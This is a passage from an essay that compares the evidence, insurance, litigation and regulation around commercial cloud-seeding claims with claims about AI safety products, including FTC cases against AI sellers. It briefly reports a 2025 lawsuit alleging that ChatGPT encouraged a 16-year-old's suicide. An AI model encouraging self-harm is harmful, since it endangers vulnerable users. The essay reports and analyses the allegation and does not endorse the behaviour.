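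Seeding may have stopped partly because the Sea of Galilee was nearly full. The Authority said that after two rainy winters it would not need the extra water for at least three years. Its economists may also have allowed for the chance that the gain was zero, though the announcement put the gain at 1.8 percent without giving the uncertainty. Both the trial and the weather made it easier to stop. GAO heard that foreign programmes often end when water supplies recover, whatever the evidence on seeding.

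In Wyoming, the evaluators decided in advance how to calculate the gain, but nobody seems to have decided what gain would be too small to pay for. People could therefore cite either 3 percent or the more hopeful 5 to 15 percent. NBC News' *Biggest Cloud-Seeding Experiment Yet Only Sparks More Debate* said the results had "changed few minds". GAO still counted Wyoming's programme as active in 2024.

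Continuing to pay for seeding wasn't necessarily foolish. NBC News gave a cost of $35 to $107 per acre-foot if seeding added 10 percent over 60 percent of the basin, and put the value of water near Vail, Colorado, at up to $40,000 per acre-foot. The $40,000 is presumably the price of a permanent right, which would cost about $2,000 a year at 5 percent interest. A buyer there who paid $107 for an acre-foot would break even if seeding had about a 5 percent chance of working, and neither trial came close to showing that the chance was lower than that. A buyer in Wyoming, where reservoir water sold for $30 to $75, would lose money at $107 even if seeding certainly worked.

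Utah raised its spending on cloud seeding before it had an outside evaluation. By August 2026, The Salt Lake Tribune reported, the state was spending nearly $16 million a year and estimated that seeding added 6 to 12 percent to precipitation, or as much as 200,000 acre-feet. At the upper estimate, the water costs about $80 per acre-foot. But one long-running programme, in the western Uinta mountains, increased snowpack by an average of 3 to 6 percent over 24 years, according to a report published by the Utah Division of Water Resources (2023). The state's newer equipment may do better. If the gain were a quarter of the upper estimate, each acre-foot would cost about $320.

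Buyers also quit for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The Central Arizona Project, which carries Colorado River water to Phoenix and Tucson, helped pay for seeding in Colorado and Utah until 2026, when it stopped during a wider fight over who gets the river's water (Hager 2026, *Arizona water agency steps back from project to boost Colorado River snow*). A Kansas official told GAO that a programme there ended partly because the public disliked it.

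### New claims and new checks in Utah

Rainmaker, the drone company at the centre of Utah's programme, announced in spring 2026 that it had unambiguously validated its technology. Its drones fly in unusual patterns, and its staff look for the same patterns on radar and satellite images. KSL's *Rainmaker touts proof that cloud seeding delivers results* reports that the company had counted 82 such signatures by April and estimated that it had produced 143 million gallons of water in Utah and Oregon.

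The method is good evidence that seeding changed those clouds, because natural changes rarely follow a drone's flight path. It is weaker evidence of how much water seeding produced, because that estimate depends on how the company converts radar echoes into snowfall. 143 million gallons is only about 440 acre-feet, or 0.2 percent of the 200,000 acre-feet that Utah gives as its upper estimate. Rainmaker says the figure probably covers a small fraction of what it produced, which may be true but can't be confirmed from the signatures.

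In March 2026, Rainmaker told a watershed council in Idaho that seeding increases precipitation from cold clouds "by up to 20%" (Rainmaker, 2026). This figure matches the top of GAO's reported range of 0 to 20% but omits the bottom. The summary of Rainmaker's Alaska report also gives a narrower range, 45 to 65 acre-feet, than the 42 to 89 given elsewhere in the report.

Katja Friedrich, whose method Rainmaker adapted, told National Geographic that scientists can produce snow and measure it, but the amount is less than they had hoped. She worries that seeding "is being oversold because we have a water crisis", and she asked what else was solving the crisis. Israel had another way to address its water shortage, which made it easier to act on a bad result.

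Rainmaker has also bought North American Weather Consultants, which had both seeded clouds in northern Utah and evaluated the results. Utah can therefore no longer treat that company's evaluations as an independent check on Rainmaker.

The state has arranged a better evaluation. The Utah Division of Water Resources' *SNOWSCAPE 2026* describes a project that the division funds and runs with the National Center for Atmospheric Research and two Utah universities. Rainmaker did the seeding, and the researchers measured 11 storms between January and March 2026, according to Deseret News' *Is cloud seeding the answer to Utah's water problems* (2026). They are now using the measurements in weather models that simulate whole seasons with and without seeding. Eleven storms are far too few to estimate the effect of seeding statistically, so the result will depend on the models, as the more optimistic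 figures from Wyoming did.

According to KSL, Joel Ferry, who runs Utah's natural resources department, told the Deseret News that validation would show seeding to be a good investment, and called seeding "the smartest thing we can be doing with our money". After saying that, he will find it awkward to cut the budget if the models show a gain of 2 percent. Utah could still make SNOWSCAPE matter more by announcing, before the results arrive, what gain would justify $16 million a year.

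Another seller has made a stronger claim on less evidence. Rain Enhancement Technologies, a Florida company, puts up 26-foot towers that release electric charge to help cloud droplets grow. It says one tower near Moab brought 15 percent more snow last winter. It put the yield at 8,750 acre-feet and said Binod Pokharel, a Utah State University researcher, had reviewed and validated that figure. Pokharel said three statistically independent methods had led to the same conclusion.

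That is more checking than many operators accept. But the check covers one tower and one winter, and the Colorado equation in the earlier example was off by 15 percent in a winter without any seeding. The company also says the winter was the driest on record, and a baseline built from ordinary winters is least reliable in a winter like that. GAO left electric devices out of its table of seeding technologies because nobody had yet demonstrated them scientifically.

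Customers are buying cloud seeding anyway. Utah's largest water conservancy district has agreed to pay for towers at two sites, according to Water Online's *Rain Enhancement Technologies Signs $1.5 Million Agreement*. A local water agency in Moab was considering contributing $50,000. Kevin Clyde, a board member, told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Salt Lake Tribune, that this was a lot of money without more proof, but that "perhaps we need to take some risk". He would consider the gamble a success if next winter looked as good, though a second wet winter could easily happen without the tower.

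### Insurers who pay for planes

Insurers seem like ideal buyers of evidence, since they pay when protection fails and employ people to calculate risks. In Alberta, property insurers have paid for cloud seeding themselves. A 1991 hailstorm in Calgary cost them more than C$300 million, and in 1996 a group of them began hiring Weather Modification Inc., which later did the seeding for Wyoming's trial, to protect Calgary and other cities. The planes release silver iodide into threatening storms, which in theory produces many small hailstones instead of fewer large ones.

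The randomised evidence for hail suppression is poor. A Swiss trial with rockets from 1977 to 1981 found no effect, and neither did a Colorado trial earlier in the 1970s. Most of the favourable evidence comes from comparisons without randomisation. A 1997 study of crop insurance records in North Dakota found losses about 45 percent lower in the seeded area than in a control area. Bruce Boe, who later worked for Weather Modification Inc., co-wrote it. In Alberta the company tries to seed every storm that threatens a city, so the insurers have no similar unseeded storms for comparison.

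The insurers may still be making a sensible purchase. Suppose the planes cost C$5 million a year and hail claims average C$500 million (both figures are invented but plausible). The programme then pays for itself if it reduces claims by 1 percent. No trial could detect an effect that small, and an insurer that thinks 5 percent is quite possible has little reason to pay for a trial that might cast doubt on the programme. In August 2024, with the programme still running, a single storm in Calgary caused about C$3 billion in insured damage. Nobody knows how much damage the storm would have done without seeding, so the loss doesn't show that seeding failed.

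Alberta's experience suggests insurers are likely to force AI developers to accept audits only if an audit costs less than the claims it prevents. Some people hope insurers will do this by refusing cover or charging more without one. But if a safeguard is cheap and the possible loss is huge, an insurer may just ask the customer to install it, without checking how well it works.

Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. In late 2025 several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related losses from some business policies. Such exclusions protect the insurer but provide no information about which models are safe.

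The signs are more encouraging for small, frequent failures. In 2025 Armilla began selling insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays if a customer's AI tool performs much worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. Such a policy requires a test before the sale, and insurers would learn from regular claims whether the test was any good. Similarly, American insurers began inspecting steam boilers in the nineteenth century because explosions were common enough to count. Insurers would have no regular claims to learn from for an attack that kills thousands of people, and the losses could exceed anything they could pay.

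### Selling rain and denying floods

A cloud seeder sued over a flood has to argue that its work added little rain to the flooded area. In 1954 an Oklahoma jury cleared Irving Krick, the best-known commercial rainmaker of the period, after property owners blamed his work for flood damage. Floods in Yuba City, California, at Christmas 1955 led to a suit against the utility Pacific Gas and Electric and its seeding contractor, North American Weather Consultants. The trial court cleared both in 1964 and held the state responsible for a failed levee.

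New York City had the same trouble with Wallace Howell, whom it had hired to make rain. In 1950 a court refused a Catskills resort's request to stop his flights, ruling that the resort's owners had no right to the clouds. After a storm that November, people in the area filed 169 claims totaling more than $2 million. The city could now lose money if his seeding was found to have worked.

Cloud seeders usually win in court because the injured person has to prove what would have happened without seeding. Even a seeder who increases rainfall by 10 percent can argue that ten of every eleven inches would have fallen anyway. The same uncertainty about the baseline prevents a buyer from proving that the product failed.

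A rare exception came from Texas in the late 1950s. Farmers had hired a company to suppress hail, and nearby ranchers complained that the planes were destroying their rain clouds. The ranchers testified that they had watched clouds break up after the planes passed. The company's experts disputed this, but the courts granted a temporary injunction against seeding over the ranchers' land. The evidence was much weaker than a scientific panel would accept, although the ranchers only wanted the flights to stop and didn't have to prove how much rain they had lost.

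Rainmaker was blamed for the floods that killed more than 130 people in central Texas in July 2025. Its chief executive, Augustus Doricko, confirmed that the company had seeded in the area on 2 July but denied any responsibility (EBU Spotlight's *Questions raised over role of cloud seeding in deadly Texas floods*). He said it had not operated in the affected area on the 3rd or 4th (PolitiFact). Six months later, the company advertised in a Washington metro station with the words "We build rain". When a congressional spokesman mocked the advertisements, Doricko replied, "That's literally exactly what we do" (E&E News' *A startup falsely blamed for triggering floods pitches cloud seeding to lawmakers*).

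The denial is much easier to believe than the slogan, and the company's lowest estimates are the best evidence for it. Rainmaker estimated that three hours of seeding in Alaska produced 57.6 acre-feet of water, enough to cover 100 square miles to a depth of about a hundredth of an inch. The clouds and the method were different in Texas, but a flood takes many inches of rain.

Some states have set rules on liability rather than leaving it to the courts. GAO found that eight of the nine states with active programmes require operators to show that they could pay for damage. By contrast, Idaho barred claims in July 2026 over seeding that the state authorises or funds, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, according to a summary from the Idaho Water Resource Board (2026). The protection covers seeding for winter snow, its main use in Idaho, but not seeding for rain or against hail.

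AI developers do something similar in their terms of service. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 as "made safe for general use". Its consumer terms in 2025 offered its services "as is", without any warranty, and limited what a customer could recover to the greater of six months of fees or $100. OpenAI's terms from December 2024 set a similar limit, using twelve months of fees, and warned users not to rely on answers as their only source of facts. Many software companies write such terms, and no developer could sensibly guarantee every answer. But a customer can gauge a company's confidence in a safety claim by checking whether it will pay anything if the claim is wrong.

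In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied causing his death and cited, among other things, its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards.

An AI developer can't rely on uncertainty as much as a cloud seeder can, because the transcript shows exactly what the model wrote, though the court still has to decide whether those words caused the harm. Terms of service bind only customers, so they offer the developer little protection if an attacker uses the model to break into a stranger's computer and the stranger sues.

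### Bans on seeding and cases against AI sellers

By July 2025, three states had banned weather modification and 29 others had considered bans, according to GAO's 2026 audit. Five of the 29, including Utah and Wyoming, also had active cloud seeding. The Salt Lake Tribune attributes the bans in Florida, Montana and Tennessee to environmental fears. Florida made weather modification a felony in 2025, with fines of up to $100,000. NOAA has never imposed the $10,000 fine for failing to report weather modification.

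None of this followed from the evidence on effectiveness. A legislature that bans seeding because it might change the weather has more confidence in the sellers' claims than the National Research Council did. Lawmakers worried about wasted money could require an independent evaluation as a condition of each contract.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act directly against false claims. Under FTC rules, a company must have reasonable evidence for a factual claim about its product before making it. The FTC therefore doesn't have to prove that the product fails, which critics of cloud seeding spent decades trying to do. It doesn't appear to have brought such a case against a cloud seeder, but it has brought several against sellers of AI, and Texas has brought one under its own law.

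| Company and product | Claim | Evidence against it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | 98 percent accurate | An independent test found 53 percent on general text | FTC order, 2025: no accuracy claims without reliable evidence, notice to customers, compliance reports |
| Evolv, weapons scanners | Detects weapons and ignores harmless items | Missed a seven-inch knife at a school; a more sensitive setting gave 50 percent false alarms | FTC settlement, 2024: no unsupported claims, and some schools could cancel their contracts |
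| Pieces Technologies, summaries of patients' records | "Severe hallucination" rate below 1 in 100,000 | Texas called the figures probably inaccurate but published no rate of its own | Texas settlement, 2024: explain how it calculates such figures, or hire an independent auditor |

Workado's 53 percent accuracy is close to useless, since a coin toss would have been right about half the time. The FTC said the product's model had been trained to classify academic writing, while Workado advertised the product for blog posts and other everyday text. The 98 percent figure may have been roughly right for academic writing, but Workado made the mistake Stanford HAI warned about, basing a broad claim on a narrow test.

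Evolv's scanners are a safety product in the ordinary sense, and thousands of children walked through them. In October 2022, a student at a school in Utica, New York, carried a knife past a scanner undetected and stabbed another student with it. One incident can't establish a miss rate, but BBC News reported that year on a private test in which the scanner missed large knives on 42 percent of 24 walk-throughs. The published version of the test report left out that result. False alarms are just as important, because a school could catch more knives only by searching about half the students, and the company had advertised a scanner that would avoid that tradeoff.

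The figure from Pieces was the most precise and probably the hardest to support. Showing an error rate that low, like showing that a safeguard stops nearly every attack, would take many tests, in this case about 300,000 checks without a severe error. The result would also depend on what counts as severe, so the demand for a definition was sensible. Pieces denied breaking the law and said it had represented its error rate accurately.

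All three cases ended in settlements without a fine, so no court tested the evidence. The remedies were mild, but no seeding company has had to accept even those. The companies were small, and their products fail in ways that a customer can eventually notice. A claim that a model won't help someone build a weapon is much harder for a consumer agency to handle, because the person harmed may not be the buyer. Only the Texas settlement mentions an independent auditor, and Pieces could avoid hiring one by explaining its own calculations.
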